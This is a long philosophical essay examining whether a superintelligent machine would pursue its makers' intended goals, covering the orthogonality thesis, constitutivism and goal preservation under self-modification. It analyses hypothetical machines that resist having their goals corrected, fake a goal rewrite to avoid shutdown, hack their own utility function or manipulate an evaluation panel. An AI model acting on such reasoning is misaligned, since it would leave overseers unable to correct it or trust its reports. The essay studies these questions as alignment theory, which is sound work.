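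Silverstein gives constitutivists a way to turn their theory into something like a prediction by denying that a shmagent would be much like an agent. If the built-in aim explains how agents can act for reasons, then a being without it would be more like an animal driven by its desires, and would be unlikely to redesign itself into a superintelligence. Kruel's premise 2 is a similar claim, and Silverstein's argument is probably the best support philosophy can give it.

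Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, gives a reason to doubt it. He imagines Martians whose behaviour comes entirely from beliefs and desires, without any commitment to the categorical imperative. They are intelligent and well informed, and they weigh considerations before deciding. Korsgaard's theory implies that they are not agents, yet they seem to have reasons, or at least something that serves the same purpose. Leffler is writing about the theory of reasons, not AI, but his description of the Martians also fits a machine that maximises expected utility fairly well. Nothing in their psychology would obviously prevent them from improving their own minds. A constitutivist could count them as agents, but would then have to give up the claim that every agent is committed to the categorical imperative.

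### Whether the aim would favour the makers

Even if constitutivists are right and every possible superintelligence has the built-in aim, Premise 4 holds only if that aim favours what the makers intended over the machine's own standard. None of the main theories seems to imply this.

The less ambitious theories support accuracy and effectiveness. Leffler allows that his objection may not affect the view that belief aims at truth, since it is not obviously implausible that only beings with beliefs have reasons for belief. On James Dreier's account, as Paakkunainen summarises it, to be an agent is to be disposed to take the recognised means to one's desired ends. The pleasure maximiser can satisfy both of these standards. Sharon Street requires only that an agent's values fit together, because she thinks we can justify a value only by appeal to our other values. The maximiser can meet this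 standard too, since it values only measured pleasure and so has very little to reconcile.

Velleman's theory would probably favour the drip as well. A machine that wants measured pleasure could make sense of connecting people to drips, but not of building a flourishing society that scores lower. This might change if the machine already thought of itself as carrying out its makers' wishes, because it would then find the drip hard to understand as its own action. But a desire for self-understanding doesn't determine how the machine thinks of itself.

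Korsgaard's theory might well rule out the drip, since one could hardly will that everyone medicate whole populations without asking them. But the machine would be following morality, and would agree with its makers only where their intentions were decent. If they had wanted it to make their own country happy at everyone else's expense, it would presumably refuse. Many people would find this more reassuring than faithfulness to the makers' intentions, which is what Kruel was arguing for.

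Michael Smith's version is closest to the case of the drip. He thinks a well-functioning agent has true beliefs about means, is good at acting on them, and has certain desires that incline it towards moral conduct. Katsafanas reports Smith's tentative suggestion that one of the desires rationality requires is for there to be as much happiness as possible. A superintelligence with that desire would want to make people happy even if nobody had told it to. Whether it used drips would depend on what happiness is, and its makers' opinion about that would be at best evidence.

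*Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on machine agency, also lends some support to the machine's own standard. It argues that a system can rewrite itself and remain a morally responsible agent only if the changes come from its existing character. By that test, a machine that discarded its own values because its makers had intended others would not be exercising its agency, unless its character already disposed it to defer to its makers.

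Constitutivism is also a poor basis for premise 4 because any aim that is constitutive of agency must be shared by every agent, including human beings. But people don't seem to need an aim of fulfilling their maker's intentions in order to act. Evolution had no intentions for them to fulfil. Parents often do have intentions for their children, but a daughter who declines to take over the family farm is no less an agent. A religious believer may answer that human beings have a maker whose intentions they ought to follow, but even the believer has to admit that atheists act without aiming to follow them.

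## Whether any level of intelligence can go with any goal

If Kruel is right, a superintelligent machine couldn't keep pursuing measured pleasure once it knew that its makers had meant something else. The orthogonality thesis implies that it could. Bostrom, who named the thesis in 2012, pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimal places of pi forever.

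The words "more or less" cover several exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal may also count as an agent's own only if it connects with how the agent makes decisions, which takes some processing power. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. None of these exceptions supports Kruel's argument, because "maximise measured pleasure" is short and doesn't concern the machine's own intelligence.

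The thesis draws support from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything about its makers' wishes and gain no new motive from learning it. Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, so Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true without it. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs incline it to do. A machine might become extremely intelligent without forming any beliefs that motivate by themselves. Or it might have nothing like our beliefs and desires, and engineers could still direct it at any goal they chose. This last suggestion comes close to assuming what it is meant to support. The overriding desire is more convincing, since many smokers sincerely believe they should stop but keep smoking.

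Bostrom also limits the thesis to intelligence, as opposed to rationality in any richer sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his own pain except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner who schedules every painful operation for a Tuesday. One could likewise insist that a machine isn't fully rational if it ignores what its makers meant, but it might still be extremely good at putting people on drips.

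### Armstrong's case for the thesis

Armstrong gives the fullest defence of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He concedes that it is false if taken literally, and he sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to check. He then argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

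He starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. It does so whatever the signal's author intended, so a superb reasoner can be indifferent to that intention without contradiction. But no computer could run AIXI. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, adds that one computable variant of AIXI can have goals only about its own sensory data, and that it would be hard to give it a goal about the outside world, such as creating huge diamonds.

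Armstrong moves from AIXI to machines that could exist by imagining an AIXI-like designer with unlimited resources that tries to build a real machine with some goal G. Anyone who thinks that no highly intelligent machine could have goal G must believe that this designer would fail, and that a human society working on the problem for a million years would fail too. That sounds incredible, but the argument adds little evidence because, as Armstrong points out, both failures follow from the opponent's view, so a convinced opponent would expect them.

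The thesis is trivially true of agents that maximise expected utility, because a programmer can replace the utility function without changing how the agent plans. The sums in the drip example are done the same way whether the numbers stand for measured pleasure or for flourishing. But neural networks and human beings have no separate utility function to replace.

For agents of these other kinds, Armstrong appeals to the variety of human goals. If engineers can build a machine as intelligent as a person, they can presumably build one with any goal that some person has had, if only by copying that person's brain. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and high intelligence doesn't seem to narrow them much. Armstrong's list of scientists includes both the humanitarian Darwin and the vindictive Newton. This is good evidence about minds roughly as intelligent as ours,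 but weaker evidence about far more intelligent ones.

Armstrong widens the range of possible goals by turning instrumental goals into final ones. A man with a gun to his head will work hard at whatever the gunman wants, and the threat doesn't make him less intelligent. A programmer could build the same arrangement into one system, with a simple routine that punishes the rest of the system whenever it falls short of the goal G. But the threatened part would still want above all to survive, and as it became more intelligent it would presumably look for a way to disable the routine. Armstrong uses this argument only for human-level machines, where it works better.

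Armstrong's argument from Oracles is more useful against Kruel. An *Oracle* is a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the world. Armstrong connects one to a human-level machine that has goal G. The smaller machine asks what each plan would lead to and picks the plan that best achieves G, so the pair acts as a superintelligence with goal G. If G is measured pleasure, the smaller machine can ask what its makers meant by happiness, get a perfect answer, and then ask which plan yields the most measured pleasure and choose the drip. The Oracle supplies all the intelligence needed to understand the makers, but the smaller machine's goal determines what the pair does. A critic could object that the Oracle might have goals of its own and refuse to help, or that a human-level machine wouldn't know what to ask, but neither objection shows that the pair is impossible. A critic who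 says that nobody could build an Oracle has to explain why a machine would lose its ability to predict consequences as soon as it served the wrong goal.

Much of Armstrong's argument is against *convergence*, the view that all superintelligences designed by people would end up with one of a small set of goals. He points out that designers who suspected this would do everything they could to prevent it, and that convergence requires all of them to fail. Kruel's argument doesn't depend on convergence. He could accept that superintelligences' goals would vary as widely as their makers' intentions, so that people who wanted a machine to make paperclips would get one. But he has to deny that a superintelligence could want paperclips for their own sake. If it could, people who intended something else might build such a machine by accident, and learning what they really wanted would give it no reason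 to stop making paperclips.

### Possible, easy or likely

Writers who accept the orthogonality thesis may hold a weak or a strong form of it. The weak form, as Yudkowsky states it, is that for any achievable goal, at least one possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent needs no special twist or defect, and that its task is no harder than the goal itself makes it. He asks us to imagine aliens who pay a fortune for every paperclip people make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and a machine that wanted paperclips without being paid could reason the same way. The strong form would be false if the unpaid machine needed a blind spot to stop it noticing how pointless paperclips are, and the blind spot made it less intelligent than the paid humans. The example makes this seem unlikely for planning. But the paid humans would want the money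 for reasons of their own, so the example doesn't show how stable a mind would be if paperclips were all it wanted.

Neither form implies that machines with different goals are equally easy to build. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis doesn't mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. He also expects a goal like making paperclips to be easier to build in than human-like values. According to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks it quite possible that only some goals would stay stable in a powerful machine that reflected on them, and that human-friendly goals might not be among them.

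The possibility of such machines does not establish how likely they are in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people in the effective altruism movement for treating the possibility of an unfriendly AI as a probability, or even a near certainty. In a small poll on what the thesis implied, 14 of 16 respondents said that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The polls are too small to show how common the confusion is. The distinction matters because nearly all software developers would rather not wipe out humanity, so machines with compatible goals could be common in practice even if they made up a tiny share of all possible minds.

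One possible agent that reasons superbly but doesn't read its goal charitably is enough to refute the claim that any rational agent would, even if nobody ever builds it. Forecasting danger requires knowing much more, including which machines people will build and what goals those machines will probably have. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a suitably modest conclusion from the thesis. Training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, so if most possible goals give an agent reason to seek power, people shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that their own system won't seek it.

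Kruel could make the weaker claim that most superintelligences people are likely to build would read their goals charitably. That may be true, but whether they did so would then depend on how people built them.

### Playing chess without wanting checkmate

In a 2013 exchange with Bensinger, Kruel argued that goals and capabilities are not independent. He asked how a chess computer could beat people if checkmate were not its final goal. Bensinger replied that evolution didn't design people for chess, and that they win at it without having checkmate as their final goal. A grandmaster, for example, may be playing for the prize money.

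So not every skill needs a matching final goal, but Kruel had a better point about how machines acquire skills. Nobody can define winning at mathematics as exactly as winning at chess. A machine that rewrites itself needs a standard for judging whether a change is an improvement, and it might never get far if its goal were too vague for it to tell success from failure. This is a reason to doubt that anyone will soon build a successful seed AI, but not a reason to expect one to interpret its goals charitably, since an instrument reading is an exact standard and "what we meant" is a vague one. Bensinger warned Kruel not to switch between saying that a superintelligence is too hard to make and saying that it would probably be safe.

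Armstrong repeats an online commenter's joking question about how good at chess a computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. The analogy is limited because a machine that could take over the world would have a great deal of information about hunger, unlike a chess program, which has none.

### General intelligence and the game of Go

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) base their objection on this difference. They argue that the usual case for thinking AI might destroy humanity uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think this requires general intelligence, like ours but greater, which includes the ability to step back from a task. The other premise is the orthogonality thesis, which they find plausible only for instrumental intelligence,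 the ability to find means to a given goal. They accept each premise in its own sense but deny that the conclusion follows from the two together.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A chess computer that never looks beyond the board threatens nobody. If it decides to seize the world's electricity to play better, it has looked beyond the board, and Müller and Cannon ask why it would never go on to consider whether chess matters. They also imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. People who fear AI expect this program to realise that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but apparently not that some things matter more than winning at Go, and Müller and Cannon think this limit is arbitrary. Their general doesn't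 quite support them, however, because all her reconsidering serves the aim of winning the war.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) examines four explanations Müller and Cannon list for why a superintelligence might keep a bad goal. If the machine were unable to reflect on its goals, it wouldn't be superintelligent. If it revised a goal but didn't act on the revision, the revised goal wouldn't be its goal, since a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. It might be able to reflect on its final goal but seldom do so; Häggström considers this an open question that may depend on the machine's design. Or it might reflect and keep the goal, which is what he expects. A machine comparing the goal of preserving ecosystems with that of making paperclips needs a standard for the comparison, and the standard it has is the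 number of paperclips.

Häggström allows for exceptions, in which a machine would have reason to change its goal. A more powerful machine might offer to build a heap of 10^17 paperclips if a paperclip maximiser adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threaten to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip within reach if it refused. Changing its goal would then be the maximiser's best way to get paperclips.

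Häggström also replies to the charge of arbitrariness. He argues that the Go program can consider any proposition that people can but accepts only those it finds true, and that this is no more a defect than a superintelligence's failure to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. To this program, he says, "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, so it would reject the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. This is unconvincing because a superintelligence would know that Müller and Cannon were not talking about Go. His later version is better. If the statement means that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, the program can agree and carry on, because its goal is to win at Go.

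Agreement might make a difference if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if knowing them compelled it to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that his defence is a little circular because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, which the Tall Order would call into question. He also mentions an intermediate possibility, in which reflection leads superintelligences to one of several goals, depending on where each started.

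### Knowing what is right and not caring

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung considers whether moral ability comes with intelligence. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that people learn to respond to a situation's moral and non-moral features together, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, a machine that excelled at everything else would probably excel at moral reasoning too. Dung replies that this would not count against the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis is about final goals, and a superintelligence could write the best papers in ethics while its only final goal was to make paperclips.

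Humans seem to be a counterexample, since they often change their goals after thinking about them. Dung suggests that our final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is rather too convenient, as it makes most of what people live for merely instrumental. His other reply, that machines may simply differ from us, is stronger.

He then turns to an argument from metaethics, the study of what morality is. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that objective moral truths exist, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards *moral internalism*. The strong version of internalism that Dung discusses holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. If both views are true and a superintelligence can know the moral truths,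 it seems to follow that it would want to act on them.

Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. Most internalists accept that a professor of ethics could always give the right answer and never feel inclined to act on it, but they deny that she would be sincerely judging what she ought to do. They could say the same about a superintelligence that declared killing to be wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but that would not make it any less dangerous. An internalist could go further and claim that such a machine must lack some understanding that it needs for its plans. Yudkowsky replies by imagining a machine that predicts what people will say and think about morality with extreme accuracy, and asking what practical disadvantage it would suffer.

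### What training and competition favour

Dung's positive evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to increase a numerical reward. Engineers can train capable systems on very different rewards, and some game-playing systems have learnt to move in circles indefinitely because that earned points. He leaves open whether engineers could produce broad, real-world ability with just any reward. A commenter under *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis* says that agents don't learn to beat the video game Minecraft when rewarded only for winning, but do much better with rewards for exploring and gathering resources. This gives a reason for doubt, because it shows that the choice of reward affects how capable an agent becomes. But the rewards that work best in this example train the agent to pursue something other than what its trainers want. The post itself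 argues that any agent with a goal has to rank the steps towards it by value, but concludes that the final goal can still be arbitrary.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* extends this kind of doubt to competition between machines. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that a machine can know what people meant without caring. But it predicts that machines that value intelligence for its own sake would outcompete machines that have to keep translating new discoveries in physics into terms of paperclips. Having to translate may well be a disadvantage, but the essay doesn't estimate how large, and a commenter points out that ants do very well without being clever. The essay also admits that a machine with a stupid goal might win early and suppress its rivals. If its prediction is right, the winners will care about becoming more intelligent, rather than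 about paperclips or their makers' intentions.

Recent papers divide in much the same way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because values are built into evolved intelligence: what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But those values serve the organism, and a machine that acquired its values in the same way would presumably look after itself. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) agrees with Bostrom. It defines intelligence as the ability to pursue a given goal efficiently, and wisdom as the ability to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. This is partly a choice about how to use the two words. The paper notes that the orthogonality thesis would be false if intelligence implied wisdom, and an opponent who thinks it does would accept this and conclude that the thesis is false.

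*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) compares the choices of fictional machines with those of language models. It attributes 14.8 per cent of the fictional machines' problematic decisions to misinterpreted directives. It concludes that common sense comes naturally with general intelligence, which makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. But developers train language models on human writing, and usually to behave well too, so the models' common sense can't show what intelligence would produce without that training.

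*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the point more carefully. It objects to assuming without argument that a superintelligence would have a primitive grasp of morality or of human instructions. In a standard example of an AI learning the wrong goal, an agent collects keys and ignores the chests it should be opening. The paper notes that any current language model could explain why this is a mistake, which is a fair objection to anyone who predicts disaster from misunderstanding. It also says that such models are now much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. This is better evidence for Kruel's conclusion because it concerns what the models do rather than what they can explain, but it supports only a forecast about systems trained this way, not a claim about every rational agent.

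### A moral machine and an obedient one

Most of these authors ask whether a superintelligence would be moral, whereas Kruel asks whether it would do what its makers meant. If the makers' intentions are wicked, a moral machine would refuse to carry them out, as Korsgaard's theory implies.

Doing what is right can also differ from doing what the makers meant when the makers are decent. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the objectively right thing to do is to maximise pleasure minus suffering. A moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to turn as much matter as it could into *hedonium*, whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would kill us all. The programmers who asked it to make people happy would not have meant this. Bostrom suggested, as a compromise,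 leaving humanity the Milky Way and converting nearly everything else. Müller and Cannon also allow that ethics might favour human extinction, though they don't advocate it.

A proof that intelligence brings morality would therefore not show that a superintelligence reads its goals as they were meant. Metaethics also supports Kruel's view less than it supports the view that machines would be moral. Internalists think that judging "I ought to do this" brings a motive with it, but hardly anyone thinks the same of judging "this is what she meant." People routinely work out what advertisers and swindlers mean without feeling any pull to comply. A defender of the correctness argument could say that a machine morally ought to do what its makers meant. That defender would then have to establish all of Häggström's Tall Order, and also show that objective morality requires doing what the makers meant.

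## Whether a machine that improves itself would reinterpret its goal

According to Kruel's premise 3, a machine that can improve itself has to interpret its own workings, and he expected it to do so in light of what its makers wanted. Kaj Sotala answered that the machine is its programming, and compared the programming to human hunger. He admitted that people can think about why they get hungry, and might change what makes them hungry if they could modify themselves without limit. But he said they would do so to suit their own values, not because somebody else wanted them to be different.

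Sotala then imagined learning that he was really a robot disguised as a human, and that a scientist had built him to further the scientist's own goals. He would know what values the scientist had intended and could rewrite himself to have them, but he would not want to, because they would be incompatible with the values that drive him now.

Kruel replies that a machine would lack the human aversion to having one's goals revised to suit another agent. This is a fair criticism of the example, because most people hate the idea of someone else rewriting their minds, and readers who side with the robot may be reacting to that idea. But a machine also has a reason to keep its goal that doesn't depend on feelings.

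### Judging a change by the present goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Omohundro argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. A machine considering a new goal can only evaluate the change by its current goal. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation of the paper, he gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would work against everything it had cared about. The agent can foresee this, so it has a reason to guard against the change, even though it would have no regrets afterward.

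The pleasure maximiser, which scores the drip at 100 and the flourishing society at 60, can make the same comparison. Suppose it considers rewriting itself to follow its makers' intentions. The rewritten machine would build the flourishing society, so by the present machine's standard the options are worth:

Rewrite itself: 60

Stay as it is: 100

A machine that maximises measured pleasure would keep that goal. If it rewrote itself to pursue a different one, the new machine would be very satisfied with its work, but the present machine wouldn't count that satisfaction in favour of the change, because it cares only about measured pleasure. Kruel's reply to Sotala makes no difference here. The maximiser has no aversion to change, and would replace its goal at once if doing so produced more measured pleasure.

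By the same reasoning, a machine with good goals would keep them. If it already followed its makers' intentions, and was 99 per cent sure what they were, it would score staying as it is at 99.6 and becoming a pleasure maximiser at 1.

Outside pressure can reverse the result. Suppose the makers will switch the maximiser off with probability *p* unless it adopts their goal, and that it achieves nothing once off. Keeping its current goal would be worth 100 × (1 − *p*), and rewriting it would be better if *p* were above 0.4. But the maximiser would do better still by faking the rewrite, so it has a reason to make a real one only if its makers can tell the difference.

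Omohundro mentions three exceptions in which an agent might change its own utility function. An agent in a conflict might add a taste for retribution and show the change to its opponents, because a believable threat can deter them. An agent with a very large utility function might delete parts it never expects to use, to save storage. And an agent whose utility depends on the contents of its own utility function might do best by changing them, though Omohundro doubts that anyone would want to build such an agent. In all three cases, the agent makes the change because doing so serves the goal it already has.

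Omohundro also agrees with much of premise 3. He expects self-improving systems to study themselves in detail before they change anything, and to clarify their goals, since their builders may have buried those goals in a complicated algorithm. But his reason for expecting this is different. Future versions of the machine will make their own changes, and the present version can ensure that those changes serve its goals only if it has stated its goals clearly. A machine could therefore remove all the vagueness that Kruel wants removed and end up with a clear statement of a goal its makers never intended.

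A machine with several final goals is harder to predict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole, so predicting that the agent will pursue it requires assumptions about what the goals are and how much each one matters. The same is true of goal preservation. Suppose the pleasure maximiser also values its makers' approval, which they give only to machines that share their aims. If full approval were worth more than 40 points to it, it would have a reason to become an intention-follower, but only because somebody had made it value that approval.

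Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that the pleasure maximiser can change its goal without ever failing to take the means to a goal it has at the time. Before the change, it can still take the best means to measured pleasure. Afterwards, measured pleasure is no longer its goal, so neglecting it is not irrational.

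The difficulty with this argument is that the maximiser makes the decision while it still has the old goal. If it can choose between an option worth 100 and one worth 60, choosing the second looks very much like failing to take the best means to its goal. Southan et al. could still be right about what rationality requires, but a machine built to choose the highest-scoring option will choose the one worth 100 either way.

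### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Omohundro's argument assumes that a machine uses its present goal to evaluate its future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when a machine does this and when it doesn't. At each step, the agent in the paper's model chooses both an action in the world and the utility function its next version will have. In a variant of the model, the agent directly chooses its next *policy*, a rule that picks an action for every possible history.

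The agent tries to maximise its total utility over time. Each step gives it a utility *u* between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, makes later steps count for less:

total = *u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + …

This total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. Everitt and his co-authors define three agents that estimate it differently:

- A **hedonistic agent** scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
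- An **ignorant agent** scores every step with its current utility function, and assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions even after a rewrite.
- A **realistic agent** also uses its current utility function, but takes into account that a rewritten version of itself will act differently.

One example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation a score of 1.

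Suppose the agent earns an average of 0.5 per step by playing well. If it uses the bug, its current move still earns 0.5, but its later versions will not care how they play and will earn only 0.1 per step by the original standard. With γ at 0.9, these invented figures give:

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of using the bug | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Uses the bug |
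| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent expects a perfect score at every step after the change, because its new utility function will award one. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as well as before, so it is indifferent to the change. The realistic agent predicts that it would play badly, and it counts this against the change because it judges the outcome by its current utility function, which still rewards good chess.

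Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each type of agent. For a hedonistic agent, always switching to the utility function that scores everything as 1 is an optimal policy, since no policy can achieve a higher total. An ignorant agent's estimate is the same whichever modification it makes, so it may choose one that damages it. If a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by its original utility function, then every action it actually takes later will also be optimal by that function, however often it has rewritten itself.

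The proof covers one rewrite at a time. Suppose the realistic agent chose a new policy that would respond badly to some possible observation. The model gives every observation a nonzero probability, so that choice would have a lower expected value than keeping the original policy. This contradicts the assumption that the agent was acting optimally up to that point. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as ones that make it run faster while behaving much the same.

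None of the three agents behaves as Kruel predicts. The realistic agent keeps its original goal, whether or not its makers intended it. The ignorant agent might adopt the intended goal by accident, but it could just as easily adopt any other. The hedonistic agent wants to change its goal, and it comes closest to Kruel's picture of a machine with no attachment to its current goal. But it wants the goal that is easiest to satisfy, and the intended goal is usually hard. In the worst case, according to Everitt and his co-authors, it ends up caring only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores.

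### What the theorem assumes

Everitt and his co-authors admit that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents perform well by the standard of their original utility function, since they defined these agents as maximising it. The theorem is more useful for showing that, to preserve its goal, an agent has to foresee the effects of changing itself and judge them by its present goal. If it fails at either, it may lose its goal, however intelligent it is in other respects.

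The theorem improves on one in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), which showed that an agent would not modify its utility function if it changed itself only when it expected a strict improvement. The later theorem does not require that condition. Hibbard's result also bears on his dispute with Yudkowsky about smileys. If a machine's utility function counted smileys as faces, an agent of the kind Hibbard describes would learn to tell smileys from faces but leave the function unchanged.

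The theorem about the realistic agent assumes that the agent starts with a perfectly optimal policy and knows what every possible modification would do. It also assumes that the agent's utility function doesn't depend on whether it has modified itself, and that its beliefs about what it will observe don't either. This last assumption excludes Omohundro's agent that rewrites itself to frighten its opponents, because they would react to the rewrite. It also excludes makers who inspect the code and switch the machine off if they find the wrong goal.

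No real system satisfies all of these assumptions. No machine acting in the open world can find an optimal policy, and engineers can't tell exactly what most changes to a large neural network will do, so there is little reason to think the network could. Everitt and colleagues say that designers who assume an agent's actions can't affect the agent itself typically produce ignorant agents. They associate the hedonistic agent's incentive with reinforcement learning, at least where designers build the agent to optimise its utility afresh at every step.

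Ordinary learning, however, need not count as self-modification in the theorem's sense. A program that uses Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, changes its moves as it gains experience, but in the model it follows a single policy that already specifies how it will respond to each history. The theorem also does not cover developers retraining a language model, because it applies only to changes that an agent makes to itself. The chess agent could still tamper with the chess program so that it gave rewards for lost games, since the agent would be keeping its utility function and feeding it false results.

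Whether a realistic agent protects its goal also depends on the discount factor, γ. If γ is close to zero, the agent cares about almost nothing after the current step, so it has almost no reason to preserve its goal. It might let its makers replace the goal without resistance, but it wouldn't try to work out what goal they meant.

Goal preservation can make mistakes hard to correct, because a realistic agent will resist its makers' attempts to change a badly specified utility function. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) sets out formal conditions for goals that avoid this problem. The chance of an update arriving through a designated channel must never change which actions are best for the agent. The agent must also have no incentive to create other agents that would refuse such updates. A further test checks for the opposite problem, a goal that gives the agent a reason to change it.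 The test caps the value of having a new goal at the value of keeping the old one. If the cap alters the best action, the agent had something to gain from changing its goal.

A machine that met these conditions would be much like the one Kruel describes, with no aversion to having its goals revised. But engineers would have to give it such a goal. Even then, it would accept its makers' revisions but might not work out for itself what they had meant.

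### A seed written too early

Goal preservation makes the first version of a machine very important. In his 2013 essay, Bensinger argues that people who expect a superintelligence to understand us confuse it with the seed AI it grows from. The programmers write the seed's utility function without fully understanding human values, and the seed may understand them even less at that point. That function continues to guide the machine long after the machine understands those values perfectly.

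Bensinger points out that people can improve software but can't perfectly work out what humanity wants, and the first version of a self-improving AI might be in the same position. Even once a later version understood happiness well, it would still judge proposed changes to its goal by the poor account of happiness it started with.

Telling the seed to adopt better values later doesn't avoid the problem, because the programmers would have to tell it how to recognise those values, and might get that wrong too. For example, they could tell it to adopt whatever account of happiness a panel of a thousand people would endorse after a year of discussion. But if the machine's only goal were the panel's endorsement, manipulating the panel might be easier than learning anything about happiness.

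Bensinger's argument needs qualifying, because an early version of the machine might not be skilled enough to preserve its goal. If each rewrite had a 0.1 per cent chance of altering the goal unnoticed, the chance of the goal surviving 500 rewrites unchanged would be 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 per cent. The machine would then keep whatever goal it had when it became good enough at protecting it, which might not be the one in the seed. Such accidents would not tend to bring the goal closer to what the machine's makers meant.

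The makers could also correct a seed AI while it was still too weak to stop them, so a mistake in its goal would become permanent only if they failed to notice it in time. Loosemore expects the machine to repair the mistake itself, but his argument depends on the machine knowing that its reasoning can fail.

### Whether understanding could change the goal

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, the philosopher Totschnig (2020) rejects the idea that a rational agent must keep its final goal. The usual argument for this idea, which he calls the *finality argument*, is that an agent evaluates every action by its current final goal, and changing that goal would make the agent less likely to achieve it, so the agent never changes it. He thinks a machine with a general understanding of the world might well change its final goal, and would then have what he calls full autonomy, the ability to decide for itself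 what to pursue.

Totschnig begins with an objection that he considers inconclusive. People sometimes reorient their lives, for example by giving up a political cause to devote themselves to their families, so perhaps machines could too. Defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution and society have left people with a jumble of impulses and no real final goal, while engineers can give a machine a well-defined utility function. Totschnig grants that this is probably true in some cases. The reply is weaker now that engineers mostly train their systems instead of writing their goals, because a trained network may contain a jumble of impulses too.

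Totschnig's main argument is that a general intelligence would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has no authority, and is "irrelevant and moot", unless some value or principle supports it. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid given the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, the agent's own reason, its evolution or its subjective will. He expects the machine to change its original goal on any of these views.

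This argument doesn't establish that the machine would act on what it knows. The pleasure maximiser could agree that no principle supports maximising an instrument reading and keep maximising it, because its code selects plans by their scores and doesn't check whether the scores are justified. Totschnig would have to show that such a machine couldn't be generally intelligent. If the machine instead tested its goals against some deeper value, defenders of the finality argument could say that this value had been its final goal all along.

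*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a computer scientist's reply to Totschnig, describes a machine that makes paperclips because they serve humanity and switches to making something more useful once there are enough of them. Most people would probably call this machine autonomous, and Dennis doesn't see why having a fixed highest goal should make it less than fully autonomous. She also suggests that people might be able to supply the values that guide such a machine, whereas Totschnig expects the machine to find its own.

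She nevertheless agrees with Totschnig that machines may change their goals. The claim that they never would assumes that they can predict the consequences of their actions perfectly, which is impossible because a perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality itself. A machine that never chose an action it believed would change its utility function might still choose one that did. Shortcuts, such as accepting the first plan that is good enough, could also lead it to change its goal deliberately. This is a good objection to the word "never", and it is consistent with the theorem, which assumes an agent that makes no such mistakes. But it gives no reason to expect the new goal to be the one the makers intended.

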